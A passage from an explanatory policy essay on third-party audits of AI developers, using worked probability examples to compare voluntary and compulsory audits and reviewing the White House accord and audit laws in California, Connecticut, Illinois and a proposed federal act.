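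Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Biermann and others, which showed that people can find an algorithm's advice hard to judge even after using it repeatedly. This supports Zhang and colleagues' premise that users don't learn from experience which model is reliable, but it doesn't show how people respond to certificates. An experiment could test that by showing people the same AI product with and without a certificate, under a famous company's name and under an unknown one. A larger gain in trust for the unknown company would support substitution, while a larger gain for the famous one would fit the table.

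### What changes when everyone must be audited

When audits are voluntary, audiences can learn from who takes part as well as from the results. If the law requires audits, they can learn only from the results. The reverse happened in Britain, where lenders learned something new once companies could choose to drop their audit.

Suppose half of all developers are good, and 70% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones volunteer for the test from the running example and publish the result. A law then requires every developer to take the same test and publish the result. The table shows the audience's probability that a developer is good.

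| Developer | Voluntary test | Compulsory test |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers and passes | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Volunteers and fails | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Does not volunteer | 0.30 | 0.75 after a pass, 0.13 after a failure |

Compulsory audits make a pass less impressive, because passing no longer shows that the developer was willing to be tested. But audiences learn more overall, because they now see results for the half of developers that had not volunteered for an audit. The average probability they assign to a good developer being good rises from 0.66 to 0.69.

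If the compulsory test were slightly easier, so that 36% of bad developers passed instead of 30%, this advantage would disappear and audiences would learn less than they did when testing was voluntary. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues concluded that organisations assessed simply to meet a legal requirement are more likely to do the minimum. He said this can make it harder for assessors to get companies to make deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of California's audit laws, thinks strong legal requirements can stop companies from treating tests as a performance. Both could be right, because the outcome depends on how strict the requirement is.

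A developer can still show that it is willing to be examined by doing more than the law requires. If 70% of good developers and 30% of bad ones paid for a deeper assessment as well as the compulsory test, an audience that saw this choice and a pass on the compulsory test would again put the probability that the developer is good at 0.88. Hosting an embedded evaluator who is free to publish could be one way to do this. But outsiders must be able to tell a deep assessment from a shallow one, so reports need to describe what the assessor could see.

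### The White House Accord

Mascellino (2026) reported on 30 September, in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, that six AI companies had signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, although the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards.

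Desai's main criticism is that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do an assessment or what independence requires, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different levels of rigour. In Spence's terms, a careless developer can sign and hire an undemanding auditor about as cheaply as a careful developer can, so signing doesn't distinguish them. Outsiders can learn more from which assessor each company hires and on what terms.

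### California, Connecticut and Illinois

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI audits, neither of which requires developers to get an audit. One, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law must register with the state. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have an interest that would impair their objectivity, and each report must describe the audit's scope, results and limitations. If the company publishes the report, that information would help outsiders judge how deep the audit went.

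The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher tier of state-approved "independent verification organisations". The state must publish its approval criteria by May 2027, and auditors will be able to reuse some work from ISO/IEC 42001 audits. If someone sues a company over harm caused by an AI model, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Weil had described a stronger version that would have shielded certified developers from liability.

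The threat of lawsuits could encourage reliability more than certificates do, because it doesn't depend on what users understand. In the two-provider example, if an unreliable model cost its provider an extra $5 per user in expected damages, the gain from being the only reliable provider would rise from $1 million to about $3.3 million, enough to justify a $3 million investment. Courts would weaken this incentive if they gave too much weight to an easy audit.

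California may soon make audits compulsory. A state report published on 16 November recommends that licensed verifiers get enough access to test the largest developers' models throughout development, and that they give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The report also suggests that the state might assign auditors instead of letting companies hire them, which would prevent developers from shopping for a lenient one. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state could revoke the licences of auditors who lack independence or expertise. The recommendations need legislation, which lawmakers can propose when they return on 7 December. A law that Newsom signed in September already requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbot operators.

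Giving regulators unredacted findings would help the state act on them, but it wouldn't directly inform customers unless the state published a verdict. Customers could still learn something from what regulators did. If a regulator with full access and the power to stop a model left it running, that would mildly reassure customers, depending on how much they trusted the regulator.

Connecticut's programme is a voluntary pilot in which the state may approve up to five verification organisations. Fathom (2026), which backs the scheme, says companies whose products pass will get a seal of approval and evidence they can use in court. But Mondaq's *Connecticut Passes Law Significantly Regulating Use Of AI In Employment* says the law falls short of making such evidence broadly admissible. Other parts of the state's AI law took effect on 1 October.

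Because the pilot is voluntary, customers can still learn something from a developer's decision to take part. But if five certifiers kept their rejections secret, a bad developer would have more chances to pass than with the three in the earlier example, and a certificate would raise customers' belief that a developer is good from 0.5 to only 0.55.

Illinois goes furthest, with Senate Bill 315 requiring annual third-party audits that are due to start in 2028. Duball and White, in *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line in Illinois, Connecticut and New York*, describe the requirement as the first of its kind. Because the audits will be compulsory, taking part will not show that a developer was willing to be audited. Each year's pass can still add evidence of quality, as repeated tests did at first in the earlier example, but it would add much less if the developer hired the same auditor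 every year and the auditor kept making the same mistakes.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would similarly require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. Developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers, so Weil's objection to letting them hire their own referees would apply to a compulsory federal audit too.
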